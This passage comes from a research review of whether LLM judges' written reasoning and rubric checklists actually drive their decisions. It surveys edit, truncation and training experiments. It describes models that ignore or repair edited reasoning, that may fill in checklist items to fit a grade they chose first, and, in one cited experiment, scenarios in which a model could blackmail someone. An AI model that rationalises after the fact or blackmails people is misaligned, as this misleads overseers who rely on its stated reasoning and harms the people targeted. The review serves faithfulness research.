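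These rates are mostly higher than those Somov and colleagues found for models of the same size. Among cases that were consistent before the edit, Qwen-3 4B remained consistent in about 74% on RiceChem and 33% on CRUXEval. The CRUXEval comparison is more interesting because both tasks require the model to combine an edited step with information in the input. However, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane let the model write out the remaining steps, whereas a model in the CRUXEval test must go straight from the edited trace to the output. The lookups are also simpler than Python code. A model may therefore follow an edit more often when it can write out the consequences, although nobody has tested this by changing only that condition.

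Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made only counterfactual edits, to runs that were already correct, so their results are not evidence for or against the asymmetry. They advise treating success rates from text edits as upper bounds, because changing the model's internal activations instead gave a lower rate, 76.9% for the 4B model.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the original authors, published a follow-up, *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can execute, and they report that the trained models tend to derive their answers from the graph. The models in their faithfulness experiments had been rewarded whenever the stated answer matched the graph's result, so the finding concerns what training can achieve, not how ordinary models treat a rubric.

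Other recent experiments change the rubric before the judge fills it in. *RubricWorld* (2026) rewords a grader's rubric, grades the same answers under the old and new versions, and counts how many decisions each change corrects or makes wrong. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, models revised the checks that a judge applies to security reports. After Claude Opus freely revised the checks for several rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because the revised rubrics also required advice on fixing the problems. Verdicts can therefore depend heavily on the criteria. But new criteria also change what the judge looks for in the report, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the answers it writes under each criterion.

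The closest evidence on the commercial models of 2026 concerns structured output in general. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) put category definitions in the description of an output schema and asked models to classify texts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at or near 100%, so they clearly used the definitions. Several weaker configurations improved when the schema required a field of written reasoning before the label. The label may depend on what the model writes in that field, or the extra field may make the model attend more to the definitions. Changing the field's contents and asking for the label again would help distinguish these explanations.

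## If the decision follows the edit, was the original decision made that way?

In Example A, Qwen-3 8B's grade matched its checklist both before and after the experimenter marked item 7 False, although only the original checklist agreed with the student's answer. The model may grade from the student's answer when the checklist agrees with it, and from the checklist when the two conflict. It would then pass the test because its grade follows the edit, even though it ordinarily doesn't use its checklist. The test could also fail a model that ordinarily relies on its checklist, if that model counts the True marks and goes back to the student's answer only when a mark looks wrong.

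The model would also seldom write the edited checklist itself, because item 7 is marked False even though the student did explain how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The model's grade after this edit may therefore be a poor guide to how it grades after the marks it usually writes. Researchers have studied this problem mostly by editing free-form reasoning.

### The first tests on free-form reasoning

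Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised four tests that alter a chain of thought before the model answers. They ran them on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- They truncated the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.
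- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the reasoning from there.
- They paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information that the model needed.
- They replaced the reasoning with filler, a row of ellipses. Accuracy didn't improve, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more text to process.

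For both truncation and inserted mistakes, "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained. It scored each task by the area above that curve, where 0 means the answer never changed. The two tests ranked the tasks almost identically, with AQuA at the top (0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes) and the easiest science questions at the bottom (0.02 and 0.07). But the scores for mistakes were higher on all eight tasks. Truncation only removes support for the original answer, while a mistake can also support a different one. After a mistake, the model also rewrote the rest of its reasoning using random sampling, which could change some answers by chance. The kind of edit therefore affected the apparent amount of reliance more than it affected the ranking of tasks.

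Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one way in which reasoning can be unfaithful, not to prove that it is faithful. They acknowledge that they had no separate information about the model's real reasoning process to check their results against.

Truncation leaves only reasoning the model wrote itself. *LIFT* (2025) uses it as a separate check because an unnatural inserted step can distort both the later steps and the answer. Truncation works less well for checklists. A checklist with its last three items missing doesn't imply a particular grade, so the experimenter can see whether removing the items changed the grade but not whether the new grade is the right one.

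### What fixed fields and a decision rule add

An example from Lanham and colleagues shows why a decision rule is useful. A question states that 30% of an imaginary population own a TV and that 24% of those people own at least four, then asks what percentage of the whole population owns at least four. The model correctly chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. Because the answer changed, the case counts as evidence that the model used its reasoning, even though the altered reasoning didn't imply 4.67%.

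When a model's answer stays the same after an edit to its free-form reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the model ignored the edited step or never needed it. A counting rule avoids this ambiguity because six True marks imply a 6 and no other grade. The rule also determines which edits should leave the decision unchanged, so those edits can serve as placebos.

Fixed fields also prevent the model from undoing an edit. A model that reasons in prose may repeat an idea after the experimenter has removed it. *Thought Branches* measures this as *resilience*, the number of interventions needed before a sentence's content no longer reappears in the rest of the reasoning. In the checklist test, the model writes only the grade after the edit, so it can't restore the original mark.

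A model may also rely more on its written reasoning when that reasoning is structured. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the truncation and corruption tests to reasoning that breaks a question into parts. Corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

A checklist records only what it has fields for. In a *Thought Branches* experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers grouped similar sentences in its reasoning and measured how much each group affected the decision. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed strongly towards rejection. Information unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, also often counted against a candidate. A hiring rubric would probably have no line for either, so editing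 its marks wouldn't reveal their influence.

An influence can also be spread across the reasoning, with only a small effect at each point. *Thought Branches* gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. It then took reasoning that never mentioned the hint, placed increasingly long portions of it after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Similarly, if a hint made a judge slightly stricter on every rubric item, flipping one mark would not detect the hint's influence.

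### Different edits give different results

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared several edits on the same six open reasoning models. These models, now more than a year old, write a long draft of their thinking before they reply. The researchers used 198 questions from GPQA and 88 factual questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

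The researchers ended each draft with a new conclusion that favoured a different option. This was either a bare statement that the option was correct or an argument for it written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then had to answer immediately or could write an explanation first. The table shows how often four of the models gave the new conclusion's answer on GPQA, using drafts written by other models.

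| Model | Bare conclusion, immediate answer | Bare conclusion, explanation first | Argued conclusion, immediate answer | Argued conclusion, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77% | 23% | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 17% | 63% | 43% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24% | 15% | 54% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 17% | 28% | 21% |

When the models answered immediately, the 7B model followed bare conclusions almost twice as often as the DeepSeek 32B model, but the 32B model followed argued conclusions more often. Their ranking therefore depends on which kind of conclusion is tested. Skywork-OR1, which is the DeepSeek 32B model after further reinforcement learning, followed the new conclusion less often in every column.

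Writing an explanation first usually made the models follow the new conclusion less often. The checklist test resembles the condition in which the models answered immediately, because the grade comes directly after the edited marks. A judge that writes feedback between the checklist and the grade may therefore follow its checklist less often than it does in the test.

Xiong and colleagues also compared drafts by other models with the model's own drafts, and found that models weren't consistently more likely to follow an edit to their own. On GPQA, DeepSeek's 14B model followed the new conclusion in 46% of cases on average with other models' drafts and 59% with its own. For QwQ on MMLU, the rates were 13% and 9%.

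The phrasing of an edit can also affect the result. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a misleading step into a draft and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful if it openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. When the step relabelled the answer options on GPQA, QwQ met this standard 40% of the time if the step continued the earlier reasoning and 69% if it was phrased as a second thought. Under the checklist test, an open correction would count as a failure, because the decision would not match the edited checklist.

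Open correction also makes the results of *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) harder to interpret. The experiment reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let the agent regenerate the later steps. Another model then compared the new answer with the original. The paper counted a violation when the answer stayed nearly the same despite the contradictory step. The overall violation density was 0.77, and the violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

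These figures are difficult to reconcile. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but attributes the overall result to 30 traces. The three separate rates can't all come from those 30 traces, because percentages that round to 92, 96 and 20 require at least 12, 23 and 5 cases, or 40 in total.

Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning was mostly theatre, but also reports that in later steps the agent often identified the contradiction and returned to its original answer. An agent that corrects a false step and answers from the corrected reasoning is still using its written reasoning. A high violation density shows that the agent seldom followed the edits, but its original steps may still have contributed to its original answers.

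### Measuring confidence instead of changed answers

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prevented such repairs by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it. They measured the change in the model's confidence as well as the answer. Their confidence measure, LD, is the gap between the model's internal score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest alternative, scaled so that different models are comparable. The effect of corrupting a step is

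NLDD = 100 · (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The experiments covered three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic and arithmetic. On the logic problems, the average was 84.3 for Llama, 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly despite its negative average, so its high accuracy did not show that it needed its written steps.

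The effect of a corrupted step peaked about 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and steps after that point contributed little or even reduced confidence. But the procedure deletes every step after the corrupted one, so each drop in confidence combines the effect of the mistake with the effect of the missing text. Xiong and colleagues let their models continue and found that mistakes tended to influence the conclusion more when the model accepted them early in the draft. An early mistake has more later reasoning to affect if the model can continue. The position of the most important steps can therefore depend on the experiment's design.

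Measuring the model's confidence would be useful in the checklist test too. Suppose flipping item 7 lowers the probability of a grade of 7 from 0.98 to 0.60. At temperature 0, the model would still write 7, and the test would record only a failure, although the checklist had clearly influenced the model.

In a post about their research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues also measure the model's confidence in its answer. They slightly change the numbers in one step and ask for the answer straight after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered, because changing a step may have no effect when another step is enough to produce the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two effects on confidence. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5's mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

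Zhao and colleagues call steps with a real effect "true thinking" and steps with little or none "decorative". "Decorative" may be too strong for some steps, because a step that chooses the right method could be essential even if a small change to one of its numbers makes little difference.

Their other experiment is more relevant to rubrics. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that affects whether it uses a written step. Pushing the activations along this direction could make the model follow errors it had previously ignored, and pushing them the opposite way could make it ignore errors it had followed, even though the written step stayed the same. So whether a model uses a piece of text can depend on the model's internal state, and editing the text might change that state.

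### When the edit changes what the model relies on

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University. GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers step by step in 256 chains of thought with a standard format. In one example, the model adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then adds 30 to get 541. If the experimenters change the 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum, the model should write 641 if it uses the edited number. Across the steps they tested, the model wrote the result implied by the edit in 39.3% of cases. At the last step, where it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

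The researchers then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 73% of them, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 3% it carried the error through to the final answer. In the rest, it reached the correct sum without mentioning the error, either by adding a step that cancelled it or by writing the right number.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit had changed the model's method by controlling its attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from unedited runs on other problems and imposed them on the edited runs. For one addition step, this raised the share of results that followed the edit from 21.1% to 73.3%. Imposing patterns from edited runs gave only 14.7%, so holding attention fixed doesn't by itself explain the increase.

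The model appears to rely heavily on this step when its attention is held as it was in unedited runs, but to make little use of it when its attention is free to change. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may use a step in ordinary runs but reach the answer another way when someone alters that step. They point out that training rewards correct answers, which could encourage this recovery.

The 73.3% doesn't directly measure ordinary use, because the experiment altered a number and also directed attention to it that the model would not otherwise have given. The effect was also weaker for most other steps, and the task was simple arithmetic. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low rate of following edits as proof that the model normally bypasses its reasoning.

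However, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat rates from text edits as upper bounds, and Cox and colleagues found that models often followed altered reasoning they didn't need. The rate at which a model follows edits can therefore be higher or lower than its ordinary reliance on the text.

### Do models detect the alteration?

Models might also behave differently because they recognize that someone has changed their text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open reasoning models. Their accuracy at detecting changes was generally a little above chance when a prompt warned them about possible changes, and at chance when it didn't. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's, so they probably relied on a general ability to spot oddities.

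*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) changed a common word in the output of 19 open models as they wrote. The replies almost never identified the substitution, but every model's predictions of the next words became less certain. Since the changes produced garbled sentences, the predictions may have become less certain only because the text was harder to continue.

Both results suggest that asking a judge whether its checklist looks altered would be a poor control, because the judge may not report a changed mark that still affects its grade. A judge can also detect an error without detecting that someone else inserted it. GPT-OSS-20B often corrected the wrong sums in the addition experiment, but it only had to check the arithmetic to do so.

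### Using text the model could have written

*Thought Branches* deals with unnatural edits by taking the replacement text from the model itself. At a chosen point in the reasoning, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt about a plan. They compared these with sentences written by hand, by other models, and by the same model in other contexts.

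The scenarios gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The sampled sentences had much larger effects than the others, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The model's own sentences from other contexts did little, so the effect depended on whether the text fitted the context, not on who wrote it. The sampled sentences may also have been more specific, in which case some of their extra effect came from their content.

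This comparison is cleaner when the checklist has fixed wording and only the True and False marks vary. If the model samples a checklist with the same marks as one an experimenter has edited, the two texts are identical, so the model will treat them the same way under the same conditions. A natural edit therefore differs from an unnatural one only in how likely the model is to write that checklist for that student's answer.

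An experimenter can also get different checklists for the same student's answer without editing anything. With random sampling, the model may mark a borderline item True in some runs and False in others, and the experimenter can compare the grades that follow.

If the model has no hidden reasoning, it computes the grade only from the prompt, the student's answer and the checklist it has just written. Nothing else can influence both the checklist and the grade once the answer is fixed. In the notation used earlier,

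p(Y | X = x, M = m) = p(Y | X = x, do(M = m))

Comparing several checklists for one student therefore avoids the problem with comparing different students. The checklists also come from ordinary runs, so if the grade changes with the checklist, the model isn't merely following an experimenter's edit.

Suppose a model writes 100 checklists for one answer, of which 60 imply a grade of 7, 30 imply a 6 and 10 imply a 5. If it grades by counting the True marks, its grade will match the checklist every time. If it grades from the student's answer instead, it might give a 7 every time and match the checklist in only 60 runs. The experimenter can distinguish these cases using the 40 checklists that imply a 6 or a 5, without needing a reference checklist.

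This method works only for answers on which the model's marks vary, and those marks will mostly concern borderline items, such as whether a vague sentence relates repulsion to potential energy. A model might follow either mark on a borderline item but still override a mark that plainly contradicts the student's answer. When a teacher corrects a mark the model was confident about, the result is a checklist the model would seldom write, so the teacher also needs to know how the model handles such edits.

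### Comparing several kinds of edit on a rubric

The probabilities that the model assigns to True and False can be used to separate likely edits from unlikely ones. Suppose it gives False a probability of 0.3 on item 4 and 0.001 on item 7. The model would often mark item 4 False itself, but it would almost never mark item 7 False. The probability of the whole checklist is the product of the probabilities of its marks, each calculated given the marks above it. An experimenter could compare how often the decision agrees with the edited checklist when that checklist is likely and when it is unlikely.

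Ye and colleagues use a related filter for free-form reasoning. They accept a corrupted step only if its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, is at most 1.5 times the original's for arithmetic and 3.5 times for the other tasks.

If the grade follows likely checklists but not unlikely ones, the model probably uses its checklist in ordinary grading and overrides marks that clash with the student's answer. If the grade follows only the unlikely ones, the model may ordinarily grade from the answer and follow the checklist only when a change is conspicuous. The items must be worth the same number of points in both groups, or a difference in the rubric could be mistaken for a difference in the model's behaviour.

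Many judges also write a comment beside each mark. An experimenter could flip the mark alone, then also rewrite the comment to support the new mark, much as Xiong and colleagues compare conclusions with and without supporting arguments. Rewriting the comment makes the edit more coherent, but the new text could influence the grade directly. Changing only the comment in a third test would separate the two effects. Asking for the grade both immediately and after written feedback would show whether the model still follows the checklist when it has a chance to reconsider.

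These tests have different weaknesses. An improbable flip can make the model either obey the edited mark or go back to the student's answer. Sampled checklists avoid this but cover mainly borderline items, and rewritten comments add a second influence on the grade. If the grade matched the count of True marks at a similarly high rate in all the tests, no single weakness could easily explain the result. That would be good evidence that, for that model and rubric, the marks largely determine the grade in ordinary runs as well as edited ones. If the rates differed, the experimenter should report them separately, because a teacher who wants to correct a rubric needs the rate for improbable edits, while someone auditing ordinary grades needs the rate for sampled checklists.

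## How can a decision be made to depend on its rubric?

A teacher who wants the grade to follow the checklist can let a program add up the marks, so that the grade equals C(M) for every student. The teacher can also have the model grade from the marks without seeing the student's answer. The answer can then affect the grade only through the checklist, although the model may still misread or ignore the marks. Researchers can also train a model to follow its checklist, which may make it do so more often but doesn't guarantee that it will for any particular student.

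### Computing the grade with a program

Many rubric-based evaluations already leave the final score to a program. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, test agents that search the web and write research reports. Their benchmark has 203 tasks with about 20 rubric items each. A judge model marks every item Pass or Fail, and a program computes the score for the task:

s = Σ wᵣ · yᵣ / Σ wᵣ

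Here yᵣ is 1 if the report passes item r and 0 if it fails. Human annotators give each item a weight wᵣ between 0 and 1 to reflect its importance. A report that passes items with weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and fails another with a weight of 0.5 scores 1.5/2.0, or 75%.

Changing one mark changes the score by exactly that item's share of the total weight, whatever else the report contains. F_ID, F_OOD and F_Strong are therefore all 1 if the program reads the marks correctly. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool apply the decision rule, the model still had to copy its marks into a request to the tool. A program that reads the marks directly removes that step.

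The program also applies the rule exactly when the rule contains a mistake. On the silicon checklist, items 7 and 8 exclude each other, so a perfect answer earns only seven of the eight marks. With equal weights, the formula scores it 87.5%. Dividing by the highest total a student can reach would fix this, once someone has noticed the problem.

A weighted sum is also a poor fit for some standards. If a medical answer passes 19 of 20 equally weighted items but fails the one about a dangerous dose, it scores 95%. Chen and colleagues describe training systems that handle such cases with penalty items, or with vetoes that override the rest of the score. The rubric's designer has to anticipate each exception, because the program scores only what the rubric lists. A student who satisfied every item on the silicon checklist but also claimed that electrons attract one another would still get full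 marks.

The later version of *Breaking the Chain* gives a rough idea of how much a checklist can leave out, because Somov and colleagues also asked eleven of the models for a decision without a mediator. On RiceChem, average accuracy was 0.27 with or without the checklist. On AVeriTeC, it was 0.82 without the checklist and 0.61 with it. Reducing the evidence to yes-or-no answers may have discarded something the models needed. But in the first version, eight of these models averaged about 0.86 on AVeriTeC with the checklist, so the revised prompt or scoring may be responsible for the lower score instead.

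A computed grade is only as good as the marks it is computed from. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares models' marks with those of teaching assistants on RiceChem, one of its tests. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the teaching assistants on 77.8% of items, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 76.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 79.2%.

How much these errors matter depends on what the score is for. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human experts on 84.25% of 402 items, so it would get about three items wrong in a typical report. If the items had equal weights and the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, a report's score would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Averaging over 203 tasks would reduce the error to less than one point, which is accurate enough for comparing most agents. A student's grade on a single exam answer can't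 be averaged this way, and averaging doesn't help if the judge is consistently too lenient.

### Hiding the student's answer

A program can't compute a holistic essay mark, because no fixed rule combines the ratings for argument, evidence and style. The experimenter can instead ask the judge for the mark in a separate call that contains the ratings but not the essay, so that the judge can't grade the essay afresh. In the notation used earlier, p(Y | X, M) becomes p(Y | M), so the essay's controlled direct effect is zero whatever the ratings are.

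If a second call assigns the mark from the ratings alone, the essay can't affect the mark directly, but the ratings may still not have the right effect. The model could ignore them and give every essay a 6, or it could let the style rating outweigh all the others. Editing the ratings is therefore still a useful test. If the model follows the edits, the experimenter at least knows that it isn't also grading the essay directly.

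When the essay is hidden, the model has to accept a rating even if it is plainly wrong. If it could see the essay, it might detect the mistake and discount the rating. Hiding the input is impossible in TabFact and CRUXEval, where the decision rule needs the input as well as the mediator.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a version of this design for image classification before language models became common judges. Its classifiers have two parts. The first, ĉ = g(x), takes an image x and predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second, ŷ = f(ĉ), predicts the final label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those predicted concepts, so the image affects the label only through them.

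A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, and the second part then recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy on both X-rays and bird photographs. A teacher can correct a checklist in the same way, but here the second part cannot go back to the image after the correction.

Concept scores can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest. A classifier usually scores each concept between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes or no. Suppose a grading model gave "cites reduced repulsion" a score of 0.97 in answers it considered strong overall and 0.91 in answers it considered weak. Both scores mean yes, but the second part of the model could learn to use the difference as a sign of the overall grade. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes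 this problem, which researchers call *leakage*. The label then depends on the concept scores, as the design requires, but also on information beyond the concepts' intended meanings.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the extra decimals but also legitimate uncertainty. Chen and colleagues describe a training method that instead replaces True or False marks with soft scores, which can distinguish between responses that would otherwise tie.

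With a language model, leakage can be much more obvious. Many judges write a comment beside each mark, and a comment such as "a small gap in an outstanding essay" would pass the first call's overall opinion to the second. The experimenter can remove the comments, but eight True or False marks can form 256 patterns, while the silicon question has only nine possible grades, from 0 to 8. The marks alone could therefore still encode a verdict that the model reached before filling them in.

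### Training the model to follow its checklist

Somov and colleagues tried to make models rely more on the mediator by training them on pairs of replies to the same edited case. The preferred reply gives the decision that the edited mediator implies, and the rejected reply keeps the old decision. After the edit to item 7 of the silicon checklist, for example, the preferred reply would give a grade of 6 and the rejected reply a grade of 7.

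They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. It minimizes

L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x) ) − β · log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

In this formula, x is the text the model responds to, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the model being trained makes y_w more likely relative to y_l than the frozen copy does.

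Suppose that, before training, the model is four times as likely to write 7 as 6. When training starts, the two ratios in the formula are equal, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training reverses the preference, so that 6 is four times as likely as 7, the difference between the two logarithms is log 16, or about 2.8. The constant β controls how much this change affects the loss. Somov and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the loss falls only to about 0.56, and training continues to push the model towards 6.

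The table compares the later version's scores for Qwen-3 8B before and after training. The scores after training are averages over three training runs. Retention is again F_Strong divided by F_ID.

| Dataset | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
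| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

On RiceChem, strong faithfulness rises by 21 points, but retention hardly changes. Most of the gain comes from cases where the model's grade now matches its own unedited checklist, while accuracy stays at 0.30.

The paper doesn't report post-edit consistency (F_OOD) for the trained models, but its other scores put bounds on it. F_OOD is at least F_Strong, and at most F_Strong plus the share of cases that were inconsistent before the edit. On RiceChem, it is therefore between 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.71 before training, so the model may follow edits much more often or only slightly more often. On AVeriTeC, it is between 0.29 and 0.36, below the 0.41 before training.

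The large gains in accuracy and self-consistency on AVeriTeC may have nothing to do with training. In the first version of the paper, the untrained Qwen-3 8B had an accuracy of 0.91, an F_ID of 0.93 and an F_Strong of 0.29, and the trained model's scores are nearly the same, at 0.92, 0.93 and 0.29. The simplest explanation is that Somov and colleagues tested the trained model with the first version's prompt and scoring, and that training changed almost nothing on this dataset. Llama-3.1 8B doesn't fit that explanation. Its trained scores of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29 also nearly match a set of untrained scores, but those come from the later version (0.72, 0.51 and 0.26). In the first version, its untrained F_ID was 0.81.

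The RiceChem baseline is the same in both versions, so this problem doesn't affect the gain there. But the paper doesn't describe a split between training and test cases. If the same students' answers appeared in both, the model may have learned something about those answers or those four exam questions. A test on a new exam question would be more convincing. Llama also gained much less than Qwen on RiceChem. Its F_Strong rose from 0.27 to 0.29, while its F_ID fell from 0.35 to 0.31.

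Even a clear gain would not show what the model had learned. The preferred reply always follows an edited mediator, so the training rewards following edits. A model that uses its checklist only when it conflicts with the student's answer would get the same reward as one that always counts the True marks.

The rise in self-consistency on RiceChem is some evidence that ordinary grading changed too, since nobody had edited those checklists. The model may have learned to count its marks properly or to fill in the checklist to match its grade, since either change makes the two agree. Senatorov and colleagues rewarded models when the stated answer matched the result of a graph of calculations, which leaves the same ambiguity. A model can earn that reward by taking its answer from the graph or by building a graph that produces the answer it already has.

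### Filling in the items to suit a verdict

Computing the grade, hiding the input and training on edited checklists address the step from M to Y, so they don't control how the model fills in the checklist in the step from X to M.

Suppose a model decides that an answer deserves a 7 and then marks seven checklist items True to justify it. A program counts the True marks and returns 7. If a teacher changes one of them to False, the program returns 6. A test of whether the grade changes with the marks would therefore give perfect scores, even though the model chose the original grade before it filled in the checklist.

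Editing the finished checklist can't detect whether the model judged each item honestly or chose a grade first and marked the items to fit. The edit replaces the marks, so it also removes any influence the early grade had on them. The test then measures only what happens after the marks are in place, which is the same in both cases.

A model can fill in a checklist this way without making glaring errors. Many items have borderline cases, such as whether a vague sentence "relates" repulsion to potential energy. The model can move the total by a point or two by resolving a few of these cases in the same direction. Each mark would still be defensible, so a teacher who reviewed the checklist line by line might accept all of it.

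An evaluator can have the model judge each item in a separate call, without showing it the other items, their weights or the rule for combining them. The model then can't adjust one mark to make up for another, because it can't compute the total. In LIFESEARCH, the program applies the numerical weights, but the judge model still receives a label marking the item as a "must have" or "nice to have". The label shouldn't affect whether the report passes the item, so an evaluator could leave it out.

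Scoring each item in a separate call doesn't remove the halo effect. Each call still contains the whole answer, so an answer that looks impressive overall can get slightly inflated scores on every item.

### When one item's mark depends on the others

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether a judge gives an item the same mark when other items accompany it. It calls any change *rubric interference*. The researchers kept the response and the item fixed and changed the rest of the rubric in four ways:

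- They judged the item alone and then as part of the whole rubric.
- They compared a small set of items with a larger set that contained it.
- They put the same items in a different order.
- They added items from unrelated conversations.

The table compares marks from separate calls with marks from one call for the whole rubric. HealthBench contains medical conversations with items marked met or unmet, and ResearchQA contains answers to scientific questions with items scored on a five-level scale. The study used at most 10 items per response.

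| Judge model | HealthBench: items unchanged | HealthBench: whole rubric unchanged | ResearchQA: items unchanged | ResearchQA: whole rubric unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 8% | 71% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 22% | 77% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 34% | 77% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 36% | 72% | 25% |

Random variation can't explain much of this, since the models' judgments matched at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation with different random seeds. The figures for whole rubrics look worse than those for items mainly because a rubric counts as changed if even one of its marks changes. If each of 10 items independently had an 89% chance of staying the same, all 10 would stay the same only about 30% of the time. The HealthBench percentages for whole rubrics also seem to be based on only about 50 test conversations, so the true value for Qwen3-32B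 could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

Reordering rubric items or adding unrelated ones also changed the scores. All of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same for only 22% of responses when the ResearchQA items were shuffled, and for 20% when unrelated items were added. The average difference between its separate and joint scores grew with the size of the rubric, from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight.

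In one example, Qwen3-14B scored a short answer about business ethics on three five-point items. When it judged each item separately, it gave comprehension a 3, factual support a 3 and readability a 4. When it judged them together, it gave them 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, so a program that added the scores would have returned the same result even though two scores had changed.

These shifts don't look like a model adjusting its marks to fit a verdict. A model that favoured a higher grade would probably raise its marks, or at least not lower any, and a halo effect would also tend to move them in the same direction. The study's analysis of attention suggests a simpler cause. When Qwen3-14B wrote about a later item, it often attended to what it had just written about earlier ones. That analysis covers only 10 responses, and attention doesn't prove influence. Whatever the cause,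 the mark for an item depended on something besides the response and the item's own wording.

The researchers then trained each model to judge the items together as it would have judged them separately. The model evaluates the whole rubric. A slowly updated copy of the model processes the same analysis of each item without seeing the other items, and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions. On ResearchQA, this raised the share of responses with identical scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B didn't improve.

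Consistent judgments aren't necessarily accurate, and the paper acknowledges that separate judgments can also be wrong. It uses GPT-4.1 as a reference on HealthBench. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of items when it judged them separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged items separately. After training, the joint judgments of Qwen3-14B and Llama agreed with GPT-4.1 more often, but for Qwen3-8B, agreement fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Judging items together can sometimes help because one item gives useful context for another, for example by making clear that two criteria exclude each other.

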